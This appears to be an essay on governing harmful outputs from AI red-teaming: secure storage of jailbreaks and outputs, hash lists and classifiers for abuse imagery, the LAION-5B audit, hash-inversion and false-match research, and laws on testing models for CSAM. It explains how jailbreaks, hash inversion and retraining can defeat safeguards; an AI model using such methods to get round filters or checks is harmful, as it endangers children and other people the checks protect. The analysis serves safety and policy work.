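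The institutional part of the proposal is easier to apply to harmful AI outputs. Bloomfield and colleagues want clear rules that leave little to local judgment, a neutral body to enforce them, guaranteed deadlines, a right of appeal, and the same duties for private and publicly funded researchers. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules and fund a secure platform so that small laboratories could afford to comply. The rules would cover only newly created data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), published in *Science*, makes a similar case for narrow restrictions that governments regularly reassess.

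Delay can also lead to deaths. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia researcher who admires Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal, considers how it would have worked early in the pandemic. The proposal would lift its restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. A custodian of jailbreaks needs a similar emergency procedure so that a developer under attack can get the relevant prompts within hours.

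It would be harder to write equally clear rules for model outputs, because a red team can't reliably predict them from its prompts. It has to classify the outputs after the model produces them, whereas a laboratory knows what kind of data an experiment will produce and can assign a level in advance.

Some holders allow even less access. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Their statement describes no way for outside cryptographers to apply for access.

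The contrast with IBBIS probably reflects the state of the defences. Wittmann and colleagues published after the patches were in place. Replacements for the weak cryptography exist, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving even their own systems to them until the first half of 2027. The companies said that the US government's newer "post-quantum" standards don't share the weaknesses, so the public can act on the disclosure. But people outside the companies and the government can't check how serious the weaknesses are. A dated plan for giving independent cryptographers access, perhaps once critical systems have moved, would address this without making the methods public.

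### A storage protocol

Every access method relies on the holder to keep the material safe. The protocol below combines measures from several fields with others based on the nature of model outputs.

1. **Classify.** Sort the outputs by class and by how much harm a reader could do with them. Run an automated check for sexual images of children first, so that nobody opens one during ordinary sorting. Put doubtful items in the stricter class until a qualified person decides.

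2. **Minimise.** Bloomfield and colleagues advise keeping only what the stated purpose requires, and storing features computed from the data instead of the data itself where possible. The team can delete duplicates and reduce some long answers to the relevant passage. But it should keep a label for every item. In their early experiments, Khan and colleagues kept only aggregates, and so couldn't check whether their software's rules had caught the requests that the model went on to handle badly. Labels without any text would have been enough for this. The team should also keep a random sample of outputs that the grader passed as safe, because its misses are among them. If 400 such outputs contain nothing harmful, the share of misses is probably below 0.75%.

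3. **Separate prompts from outputs.** Store them in different places and link them with random item numbers. Store the labels in a third place. An analyst can then calculate success rates without opening any harmful text, and a thief who gets the outputs doesn't also get the jailbreaks that produced them.

4. **Encrypt.** University of Rochester's *Research Data Security Classifications* requires encryption for high-risk data that must stay on a local device, and the ability to delete the data remotely if someone steals it. Keep the keys away from the files. Encryption protects a lost laptop, but does nothing against a colleague who has the key.

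5. **Limit and log access.** Give access to named people for a named purpose, and remove it when they finish. Record who opened what and when, in a log that users can't alter. Monitoring can rely on this record without reading the material, for instance by flagging a sudden rise in downloads or a large download shortly before someone leaves the institution, two warning signs that Bloomfield and colleagues describe.

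6. **Keep the text out of code repositories and previews.** Version control preserves old files, so deleting one from the current version leaves it in the history and in every colleague's copy. Khan and colleagues avoid this by excluding prompts and outputs from the start. Ma and colleagues advise users not to display records in logs, previews, notebooks or monitoring systems unless they need to. These tools often copy text to places that the team's access rules don't cover.

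7. **Set a deletion date.** Choose it when the project begins, and include backups. If the team encrypted the backups with a separate key, destroying every copy of that key makes them unreadable. Old outputs are useful for comparing graders, so a named person may extend the date, but should give a written reason. Where a statute sets a preservation period, the team must follow the statute.

8. **Plan for a breach.** Decide in advance who can shut off access, who will notify the affected developers and any authority, and how to reach every recipient. The log shows what the intruder may have taken. If jailbreaks leak, developers can try to block them. If a dangerous answer leaves the archive, no patch will help, and the team can only ask hosting sites to remove the copies it finds.

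### Protecting the people who read the material

Even with strict storage, some people have to read the harmful material. Yang and colleagues warned their two annotators and let them skip items. Their annotation protocol passed an ethics review, and both annotators gave informed consent. An external company recruited them and paid them more than the local minimum wage. The instructions prohibited answering the harmful requests and restricted reuse or disclosure of the prompts. The researchers kept the annotators' names and payment details out of their research files.

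The annotators also didn't need to read the model's full answer, because they only judged whether a single word was relevant to a harmful request. The red team can similarly limit what annotators see by showing them only the passage on which two graders disagree. It can also show text before images, limit the time anyone spends on the worst categories, and offer counselling.

Letting people skip items is humane, but it can bias the results, because people are most likely to skip the most disturbing ones. Suppose annotators receive 400 outputs, skip 20, and mark 304 of the other 380 as harmful. The apparent rate is 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 76% to 81%, depending on how many of the skipped 20 are harmful. The team should publish the number of skipped items and ask another willing reader to label them, but should never press the person who skipped them to try again.

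### Routing the 10,000 outputs

Suppose, using invented numbers, the red team's collection consists of 2 images that appear to be CSAM, 150 items of terrorist propaganda, 600 detailed answers about weapons or cyberattacks, 7,248 abusive or distressing texts, and 2,000 harmless outputs that the grader flagged by mistake. The middle column lists steps or facts from the law or a named source, and the right-hand column lists the author's inferences from them.

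| Class | From a source | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| CSAM (2 images) | US law: promptly report or destroy the images, and show them to nobody except law enforcement. A provider must report them to NCMEC and preserve its report. | No access method is suitable. Publish only the count and the number of attempts. |
| Terrorist propaganda (150) | EU law: a gate that admits applicants automatically counts as public. UK law: academic research can be a reasonable excuse for possession. | Use a secure server. Check the law in each applicant's country first. |
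| Weapons and cyberattacks (600) | Microsoft: sort by hazard, let an expert committee judge applicants, and require non-disclosure. | Leave usable answers with a custodian who returns only aggregates. Move vague or wrong answers to a lower tier. |
| Abusive or distressing text (7,248) | Yang and colleagues: publish aggregates and short excerpts, and control access to the full text. | Combine manual approval with a signed agreement. Remove the names of real people. |
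| Harmless outputs (2,000) | Mu: outputs that earlier researchers had released made it possible to compare six graders. | Publish the answers with their labels. Hold back any prompt that works as a jailbreak. |

The team can also publish its grading instructions, the number of attempts, and the grader's error rate for each lawful class of content. Outsiders who doubt an error rate can apply to read the answers if they are abusive text, or send the custodian a different grader if they are about weapons.

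The weapons answers will take the most work. At five minutes each, an expert would need 50 hours to read all 600. The team would also have to find a custodian. IBBIS accepted one study that came with an endowment, and few red teams can offer one. A team without a custodian could have an independent expert read a random sample of the answers, publish the grader's error rate with the expert's name, and then delete the text. Nobody could later run a better grader on those answers, but the team would no longer have an archive it can't afford to protect.

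## Can identifiers stand in for newly generated content?

A hash list matches files that someone has already found, but a generative model can produce a new file every time it runs. *CaseLinker* (2026), which introduces software for comparing child-exploitation cases, calls hash matching highly effective on known abuse images but unable to detect an image that nobody has hashed. Supporters of sharing only identifiers can still argue that hash lists catch a great deal, because much of what circulates is old. Whether identifiers are enough depends on how much of the material is new and whether it is images or text.

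### The LAION-5B audit

Hashing works best on old images in large collections. LAION-5B, a public dataset from the non-profit LAION, has about 5.85 billion entries. Each entry gives an image's web address, its caption and some computed data, such as a score for how likely the image is to be sexual. The dataset doesn't include the images themselves, so anyone training a model on it downloads them from those addresses, as the developers of Stable Diffusion did for parts of the dataset.

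Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found many hundreds of known abuse images through these links. Thiel worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that had no authority to hold such images, and described the procedure in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

1. Thiel's team picked the entries whose scores or captions made them most suspicious and sent the web addresses to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service. Microsoft's computers fetched each image and compared its hash with those of known abuse images. By default the service accepts five addresses a second, so checking the whole dataset would have taken 37 years.
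2. The team passed the matching addresses to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose staff may lawfully look at such images. They removed false matches and marked images in which they couldn't judge the person's age.
3. The dataset came with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode what each image shows. The team searched for entries whose embeddings were close to those of confirmed images. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
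4. A classifier made by Thorn scored images that PhotoDNA had not matched, and C3P examined those with the highest scores.
5. NCMEC provided cryptographic hashes of known images, which the team compared with the exact fingerprints already in the dataset.

According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers viewed no abuse content and reported the matches to NCMEC. But only part of the work relied on identifiers alone, because a classifier has to process the image itself and people at C3P had to look at the results.

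The audit covered more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). It found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside bodies validated 1,008 of them, as 404 Media reported. The true number was probably higher, since about 30% of the addresses no longer worked. Thiel told Hendrix that the dataset might have linked to two to five times as many abuse images as the audit found, but called this a gut feeling.

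### Cleaning the dataset with partners' lists

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, and then had to remove the links without revealing which ones they were. Thiel had pointed out that if LAION deleted a few thousand entries, anyone who compared the two versions would have a list of addresses for abuse images.

LAION (2024) avoided this by also removing a much larger number of other entries that had high scores for sexual content and suspicious captions. It reports removing about 65 million entries in total, so only about one in 29,000 was a suspected link to CSAM. People who still hold the old dataset can delete the same entries without learning which ones were suspected links.

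LAION could find the matches without opening any links, by comparing its partners' lists with hashes it already had for the images in the dataset. It had computed these hashes in early 2023 so that users could tell if someone later replaced the image at an address.

| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
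| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to 2,861, but LAION reports a total of 2,236, presumably because some links matched more than one list. LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, but it had no control over copies of the original that people had already downloaded.

LAION's upper bound of 2,236 covers only working links to images that match the lists, though LAION says it refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands of links to CSAM. LAION used cryptographic hashes, which miss a known image if someone has resized it, and the lists don't include images that their compilers have never seen. The audit counted more than 2,236 suspected images. The cleaning shows that a small organisation can remove known files safely, but it can't show how many unknown ones remain.

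LAION concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough for datasets of this size and advised other laboratories to get hash lists from child-safety organisations. Thiel similarly said that LAION could have removed every known image while assembling the dataset if it had consulted such an organisation.

### How much abuse imagery is new

Hash matching can recognise a generated image as easily as a photograph, but only after someone has found, assessed and hashed it. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains that IWF adds realistic generated images to its ordinary hash list and cartoons or drawings to a separate one, and marks each item as AI-generated in its hash record. C3P's web crawler compares images with a database of known material, and C3P's research director, Jacques Marcoux, told Future of Good that the crawler can't match AI-generated imagery.

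Several organisations publish figures on how much of the material they receive is new, but they measure different things.

| Organisation | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| NCMEC, 2025 | 48% of 29.4 million reported images and 28% of 26.3 million videos | Distinct files, which may be years old |
| INHOPE, an international network of hotlines, 2024 | 37% of 2.5 million web addresses | Content that analysts had not seen before |
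| IWF, 2025 | 62% of 514,831 images and videos | Newly identified items among those its staff assessed, which also included old items they were rechecking |

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* offers the best evidence for using hash lists. About half of the images and nearly three quarters of the videos that companies reported were repeats, and pictures of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

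The INHOPE share is much less stable. According to *A record number of two and a half million URLs*, a summary by the Hungarian media authority NMHH, 689,523 of the 785,322 addresses examined in 2023 (88%) were new. In 2024 the share fell to 37% because analysts examined far more old content, even though the number of new addresses rose by a third. The 2023 figure for new content also exceeds the figure for presumed illegal content, so some of the new content must have been legal. None of these shares measures the proportion of abuse images that a hash list would miss.

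AI-generated material is still a small part of the total, but it is growing quickly. About 1% of the abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025 were AI-generated (4,586 of 449,298). The IWF also found 3,443 AI-generated videos, up from 13 the year before, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). Hotlines received 8,077 reports of computer-generated CSAM in the first quarter of 2026, 151% more than in the previous quarter, according to Better Internet for Kids.

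These are probably undercounts, because people often can't tell that an image is generated. According to Euronews' *Infinite violations* (2026), the IWF labels an item as AI-generated if, for example, it contains obvious mistakes or the victim says it is AI-generated. The IWF adds that its analysts can recognise some images as synthetic only because they know the child and that the scene never happened.

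Companies are even less likely to apply the label. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff classed more than 158,000 reported files as AI-generated, while companies marked only about 11,000, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) explains that some platforms label only files they are confident about or that their own tools produced. Developers can build a label into everything their models generate. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt think this would help moderators and police, though offenders have little incentive to disclose that an image is generated (*Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*).

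Hashes can't match a newly generated image, but they can sometimes prevent one from being made. NCMEC counts more than 400,000 AI-related reports for 2025, of which over 145,000 involved people who used AI tools to alter or otherwise engage with an existing CSAM file. If that file's hash is on a list, the company running the tool can block the upload before the model produces anything. This doesn't help when someone starts from a text prompt or an innocent photograph.

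Another option is to hash the model instead of its outputs. Kale and colleagues report that some hosting sites use hashes to block uploads of models known to be optimised for producing CSAM. Blocking one model can prevent any number of images from being generated. But the hashes are cryptographic, so they match only exact copies of the model file.

### What classifiers add and get wrong

Classifiers, unlike hashes, can flag an image that nobody has seen before. In the LAION-5B audit, C3P confirmed new candidates as well as known images. Once an authorised person has confirmed an image that a classifier flagged, its hash can go onto a list.

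The classifiers' error rates are hard to estimate. Kale and colleagues point out that even organisations with lawful access to CSAM have no public benchmark on which to evaluate their tools. Researchers can measure some of the component tasks with legal images, and the results are discouraging. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Cretu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested many ways of detecting children in pictures so that a developer could remove them from a training set. It used children wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for the combination of children and sexual content. Even after filtering removed 94% of the pictures of children, models could still generate a child wearing glasses. Raters did not always agree on whether a picture showed a child, so part of the error comes from the ambiguity of the question.

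Datasets used to train classifiers can also contain illegal material. NudeNet is a dataset of more than 700,000 images that researchers used to train a nudity detector. According to 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*, C3P found more than 120 images of identified or known abuse victims in it, and more than 250 academic works had used or cited it. Checking the images against a hash list before release could have caught those already on the list.

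### Why text is harder

Copies of a photograph usually still look like the photograph, but a model can give the same dangerous instructions in entirely different words. Text is also rare in existing databases, including GIFCT's.

Changing one character in a 2,000-word answer gives it an entirely different SHA-256 hash. Software can remove differences in capitalization and spacing before it computes the hash, but a model's answers to the same prompt usually differ by much more than that.

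Publishing the hash of a short text can also let someone work out what the text says. Suppose one of the red team's outputs is a threat that reads "I know you live at number 47", and the team publishes its hash. Someone who can guess the rest of the sentence can find the house number by hashing the sentence with each number from 1 to 999 until one hash matches. Long answers are much harder to guess. If a 300-word answer had just two equally plausible choices for each word, there would be about 10<sup>90</sup> possible versions.

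Even so, anyone who already has a copy of a long answer can check whether it is on the list. This is useful for tracing a leak, but it is dangerous if the list also records which weapons answers an expert judged correct, because an attacker with several answers could then learn which to trust.

A keyed hash reduces this risk. The holders mix a secret key into the computation, so people without the key can't test guesses. But everyone who needs to compare texts must have the key, so a dishonest member can still test guesses against the list.

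### Recognising similar texts

Near-duplicate hashes can recognise a text after small edits. A common method splits each text into overlapping runs of three words, hashes every run, and measures how many runs two texts share. A 300-word answer has 298 runs. If someone changes one word in the middle, three runs change, so the two versions share 295 of their 301 distinct runs, a similarity of 98%. A new answer to the same prompt may share almost no runs with the first, even if it gives the same instructions.

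Hashes that can match similar texts also make the original text easier to guess. A vocabulary of 10,000 common words allows a trillion three-word sequences, few enough for one modern graphics card to try. Because the sequences overlap, someone who identified many of them could piece together much of the text. Holders can reveal less by sharing only a small sample of each text's hashes, but this makes the similarity estimate less accurate.

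Embeddings could match a paraphrased attack plan that every hash would miss, because two texts that express the same thing in different words usually have similar embeddings. But embeddings largely reflect the subject of a text, so a refusal to discuss a weapon may have a similar embedding to an answer that explains it. Embeddings can also reveal the text they were made from. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris and colleagues (2023) reconstructed 92% of 32-token passages (roughly 25 words) word for word from their embeddings. A team that shares embeddings of its harmful outputs should therefore protect them almost as carefully as the outputs.

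The same trade-off affects images. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Cretu and colleagues (2023) explain that modern perceptual hashing programs are effectively trained models that produce embeddings. PDQ and PhotoDNA are older and simpler programs.

### What hashes can still do for a text dataset

Hashes can't be used to identify a newly worded answer, but they can be used to check that an existing dataset hasn't changed. A red team can publish a single SHA-256 hash of its archive with its paper. If a custodian later gives an auditor access to the archive, the auditor can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has altered or removed any outputs since publication. The hash can't show that the team included every output in the first place.

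Hashes also find duplicates. If 900 of the 10,000 outputs are the same stock sentence, the team can label it once and report how often it occurred. Finding duplicates also matters when training a classifier, because an answer that appears in both the training data and the test set makes the classifier seem better than it is.

Two laboratories may also want to know how much their collections overlap without revealing the items they don't share. If they exchanged hashes, each could work out some of the other's short texts by hashing guesses and looking for matches. Private set intersection, a family of cryptographic methods, avoids this. One version uses the fact that raising a number to two powers gives the same result in either order.

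In this small example, the laboratories have turned each text into a number. Laboratory A holds 4 and 9, and laboratory B holds 9 and 13. Each laboratory raises its numbers to its secret power, which is 3 for A and 5 for B, then sends the results to the other laboratory, which raises them to its own power. After every calculation, they divide by 23 and keep only the remainder.

| Text | Held by | After the holder's power | After both powers |
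|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | 18 | 3 |
| 9 | A | 16 | 6 |
| 9 | B | 8 | 6 |
| 13 | B | 4 | 18 |

Only the 6 appears for both laboratories, so they share one text. If they shuffle the results before returning them, they learn the size of the overlap but not which texts are in it. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work out the secret powers.

The calculation finds only texts that were identical before hashing. It also can't stop laboratory B from adding guesses to its own list to see whether A has them. The laboratories can reduce this risk by limiting the size of the lists, allowing only one comparison, or having an independent body confirm that the lists contain only real outputs.

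### Partial reconstruction of images

Researchers disagree about how much of a picture someone can recover from its perceptual hash. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) notes that Microsoft first described PhotoDNA hashes as irreversible, and that a blog post later challenged this. Using hashes from Apple's NeuralHash, other researchers could sometimes tell what kind of object a picture showed, but a study of PhotoDNA found that it resisted such attempts.

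Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, trained generative models to reconstruct photographs of celebrities' faces from four kinds of hash. They used a graphics card released in 2015 and only 1,000 training pictures for each model. The reconstructions showed hair colour, hair length, face shape and some of the background.

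They also measured how similar the reconstructions were to the originals. The table converts their PDQ percentages into the number of bits that differ. Unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits, and PDQ's threshold for a confident match is 30.

| Hash used for the reconstruction | Average difference from the original | Smallest difference |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 99 bits | 70 bits |
| aHash, a simple older method | 108 bits | 72 bits |
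| PDQ | 116 bits | 78 bits |
| NeuralHash | 120 bits | 84 bits |

By this measure, even the closest reconstruction was far from a copy, and some of the resemblance would exist between any two portraits with similar framing. Unrelated pictures reach about 50% similarity, so a score of 50% is not evidence that a reconstruction resembles the original, although Hawkes and colleagues argue that it means half of the image's features are correct. Their aHash comparisons gave much higher scores, up to 96.88% for a picture reconstructed from PDQ.

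Bit counts don't measure the risk to victims, though. A picture with the right hair, face shape and room could embarrass or identify someone even if no program would match it to the original. Take It Down uses PDQ, and its website told users that nobody could recreate an image from its hash. The experiment shows that this assurance was too broad. Hawkes and colleagues wrote to NCMEC twice in 2023 and had received no reply when they published.

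They advise people to submit a hash only if the image is already online or they have serious reason to expect that someone will upload it. A child threatened with publication has such a reason, so the advice doesn't undermine the service's main purpose, but it does count against hashing every private picture as a precaution.

### False matches

Researchers have also shown they can make a harmless image match a listed one in PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash. False matches also occur without an attacker, as Amazon found when it scanned public data intended for training its models.

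Amazon reported 1,098,047 suspected abuse images and videos from this scanning to NCMEC in 2025. Human reviewers confirmed only 4,376 and found that the other 1,093,671 (99.60%) were false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports. It had used a loose threshold so as not to miss anything, as a spokesperson explained in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026).

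Even a low false positive rate could have produced this result, because real abuse images were so rare among the scanned items. Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If it scanned two billion, fewer than one harmless item in 1,800 triggered a false match, but false matches still outnumbered real abuse images by 250 to one. Amazon says it has since changed its detection to reduce the false positive rate.

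The mistakes also gave the public a false impression of how much abuse material AI generates. NCMEC's annual report counts 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, more than 1.1 million of them from Amazon's scanning. Stanford CIS explains that Amazon's reports concerned suspected matches with known images in training data, not images made by a model.

The harm from a false match depends on how the match is used. A loose threshold makes sense for filtering training data, because losing a million harmless pictures from a set of billions does little damage. But a million false reports can delay investigators who are looking for a child in danger. Human review before reporting would prevent most false reports, but more people would have to look at possible abuse images. NCMEC has analysts check each file at least three times before adding its hash to the list it shares with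 companies. Those checks keep wrong entries off the list, but a loose threshold can still match an unrelated picture to a correct entry.

### Protecting the lists

Organizations usually guard against reconstruction and misuse by restricting who gets the hashes. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, and 54 IWF members subscribed to its hash lists. Storing the list on users' phones to check images there would weaken this protection. *Outside Looking In* (2022) points out that a malicious user might be able to discover the hashes.

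LAION has suggested that researchers could openly share lists of hashes if they mixed in vast numbers of irrelevant ones. This could work for cleaning a training set, where the extra hashes would only remove some harmless pictures. A platform couldn't use such a list to report its users, because a match could be a harmless picture.

Hawkes and colleagues recommend private set intersection for Take It Down. Participating companies would learn which reported images they already store, and the remaining hashes would stay secret. This is difficult at scale because a large platform has to compare billions of images with a short list from each user. Hawkes and colleagues knew of no method designed for that arrangement and planned to develop one.

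Keyed hashes are easier to deploy but recognise fewer altered copies. If a company puts a PDQ hash through a keyed cryptographic hash, two results match only if the PDQ hashes were identical. In the Australian police tests of converted images, almost 95% of the images kept the same PDQ hash, so a keyed version would have matched them. It would have missed the rest, nearly all of which ordinary PDQ matching recognised.

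## Should testers be allowed to generate and hold illegal material?

Hash lists and classifiers deal with images that already exist. A developer about to release an image generator also needs to know whether people could use it to produce CSAM. For most hazards, a red team finds out by trying to generate the harmful material. But *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the United States and several other countries, trying to generate CSAM is unlawful whatever the tester's intent and even if the attempt fails.

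Stanford legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn wants Congress to change this. She told Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, that companies may sincerely want safer models but take a legal risk if they test them, while offenders can try anything. Some people fear that offenders would pose as safety staff to gain an exemption's protection, and Pfefferkorn has also met resistance on Capitol Hill to doing "Big Tech" a favour. Another objection is that testing creates more of the material. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, regard generating a new abuse image as revictimisation in itself.

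Outsiders can't tell how much testing AI companies already do. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mithani that the company's own experts red team for child sexual exploitation material, but few companies discuss the subject. Kale and colleagues looked at 14 widely used image and video generators. Nine had a public model card or system card, a document that describes the model and its testing. Only two of these cards, for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2, reported any evaluation for CSAM. The other developers may have tested without saying so.

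### The testing defence in Britain

The British government has accepted the developers' argument. In November 2025, the Home Office wrote in the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* that the law either blocked companies from testing for CSAM or exposed them to significant legal risk, so they couldn't tell when their safeguards failed. The bill already allowed ministers to authorise tests of suspected CSAM generators. Hanson (2025), *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, announced changes that extended that power to AI models in general and to some illegal images of adults.

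Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows ministers to make regulations that give authorised people a defence while they test technology. Testing can mean investigating whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, as police might do with an image generator on a suspect's laptop. It can also mean checking whether people could use a technology to create such material, which a developer needs to know before releasing a general-purpose model.

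In England and Wales, the defence can apply to these offences, and the Act has similar lists for Scotland and Northern Ireland:

- making, distributing or possessing indecent images of children, including possessing drawings and other unrealistic images
- the new offence concerning AI tools that someone designed to create CSAM
- possessing a "paedophile manual", which gives advice on abusing children
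- creating, requesting or sharing intimate images of adults without their consent
- possessing extreme pornography, or possessing or publishing pornographic images of strangulation
- publishing obscene material or sending indecent messages over a public network

The list includes making an indecent image, so the new defence can cover that offence, which the ordinary "legitimate reason" defence doesn't. The list doesn't include terrorism offences, so a British team that keeps a model's practical plan for an attack still has to rely on the reasonable excuse for academic research. Ministers can change the list by further regulations.

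Regulations can also attach conditions to an authorisation, and allow ministers to vary, suspend or withdraw it. Ministers can charge fees to recover their costs. They can also create offences, punishable by a fine, for testers who break the conditions. The Home Office thought criminal penalties might be necessary because the material is so sensitive and the underlying offences so serious. It is unclear from the Act whether a tester who breaks a condition also loses the defence. Without it, a tester could face up to ten years in prison for making an indecent image of a child.

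Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but they don't vote on which testers ministers authorise or on the conditions set for each one. The minister promised rigorous oversight and mandatory safeguards, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Whether testers are subject to either will depend on the regulations and on decisions that ministers can make without publishing their reasons.

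Ministers have had the power to make regulations since 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until they use it. Mai and colleagues, three of whom work at UK AISI, wrote in November 2026 that the defence had not yet been implemented. No company or researcher could therefore rely on it at that time.

Outside researchers could eventually qualify. The Act refers to authorised "persons" and does not require them to work for the model's developer. The Home Office memorandum mentions organisations with a legitimate need to test. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says ministers could permit relevant organisations to possess CSAM generators to study what the generators can do. A university or charity could fit these descriptions, though high fees might deter a small one.

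It is less clear how long an authorised tester could keep the images. The bill's earlier provisions expressly mentioned retaining information. The Act instead covers activities "in connection with" testing, which is probably broad enough to include keeping an image while someone checks the result. Keeping the images permanently or using them to train a filter would be harder to justify, since neither tests what a model can do.

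### Proposals in the United States

Mai and colleagues found no comparable exemption in US law. Pfefferkorn prefers a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects defined good-faith conduct from prosecution or lawsuits. Congress would pass a short, narrow statute that lets companies test their models for CSAM. Pfefferkorn would base the statute on the REPORT Act, which the Senate passed by unanimous consent and the House by voice vote.

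The Justice Department could act without Congress by publishing a "comfort letter", a statement that it won't prosecute this kind of testing. It set a precedent in 2022 by adopting a policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking statute. But a comfort letter wouldn't bind state prosecutors, and a later administration could withdraw it. An executive order would be just as easy to reverse. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but Pfefferkorn doubts that this would work for a whole industry.

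Some states have tried to protect testers. Mithani reports that Arkansas's law against possessing CSAM exempts adversarial testing. Mai and colleagues list no state testing exemptions, perhaps because they were looking for schemes that approve particular organisations, as the British one does. Even with a state exemption, a tester in Arkansas can still face federal charges.

The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would encourage developers to screen their training data for known CSAM, as LAION eventually did, but it wouldn't help testers who need to generate new images. The bill will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. OpenAI has set out its own policy proposals in a child-safety blueprint, but they give no one legal protection unless lawmakers adopt them.

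| Measure | Status | Would it protect an outside researcher who generates CSAM in a test? |
|---|---|---|
| UK testing defence | Power in force since June 2026, but not yet implemented in November | Yes, if ministers authorise the researcher |
| US federal safe harbour | Proposal | Only with a contract from the company, under the limit Pfefferkorn suggests |
| Justice Department comfort letter | Proposal | Possibly, but only from federal prosecution |
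| Arkansas exemption | State law | Not from federal prosecution |
| PROACTIV AI Data Act | Senate bill | No, because it concerns training data |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Company proposal | Not unless lawmakers adopt it |

Pfefferkorn suggests granting immunity only to a company's employees and people under contract with it, so that offenders can't pose as testers. This rule would be easy to administer, but it would let each company decide who may test its models. A university group that suspected a company of hiding a weakness would need that company's permission to look for it. The British scheme avoids this problem because ministers choose the testers, though they may choose slowly or refuse critics without giving reasons.

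Kale and colleagues want policymakers to create secure ways for vetted institutions to evaluate models for CSAM. They acknowledge that this would need careful rules to prevent misuse, leaks and harm to the people who see the material. An independent laboratory could qualify under such a scheme without being hired by the model's developer.

The objection that a safe harbour would help large companies is weaker. A safe harbour can protect a company from prosecution for running a test without protecting it from liability for what its released model does. Congress could also require companies to report their test results to a regulator, which would make it harder for them to claim that they couldn't have known about a weakness.

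The strongest reason to refuse testers an exemption would be that they don't need one. Researchers have tried to do without one by using harmless stand-ins for CSAM, inspecting a model's inner workings, or working through organisations that already have legal authority.

### Tests with lawful stand-ins

A model can often combine concepts it learned separately. Thorn, the child-safety non-profit, therefore suggests that a model that can depict both children and naked adults can probably produce CSAM, even if nobody trained it on any. Thorn and others advise developers to remove pictures of children from training data that also includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow these recommendations. To test whether removing the pictures works, researchers need a combination of concepts that is legal to generate.

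*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* used pictures of children wearing glasses as a stand-in for illegal material because glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and how old they seem. The filter that caught 94% of the children in one collection also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children. The researchers trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two collections, of 2.3 million and 34.3 million pictures. They estimate that filtering left about 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller collection and about 519,000 in the larger.

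Human raters judged whether the resulting images showed a child wearing glasses. The researchers used these ratings to estimate how many attempts a person would need for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so 12 attempts at a 23% success rate give a chance of about 96%. With ordinary prompts, a person would need 12 attempts on the filtered model from the smaller collection and 9 on the filtered model from the larger one. Automated help in choosing prompts reduced these numbers to 9 and 7.

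Filtering had some effect. Raters were less confident that the filtered models' images showed a child wearing glasses, and the children's average apparent age rose from about 7 to 15. A 15-year-old is still a child in law, so the filter changed the kind of image the model produced more than it prevented the offence those images stood in for. Retraining the filtered models removed most of the remaining protection.

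The researchers also examined what would happen if a filter missed nothing. They used a Pokémon character that first appeared after an image generator's release, so the model couldn't have seen it in training. No prompt produced the character. After further training on pictures of it, 87 of 100 images showed the character wearing glasses. Filtering therefore offers little protection once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can then train the model further.

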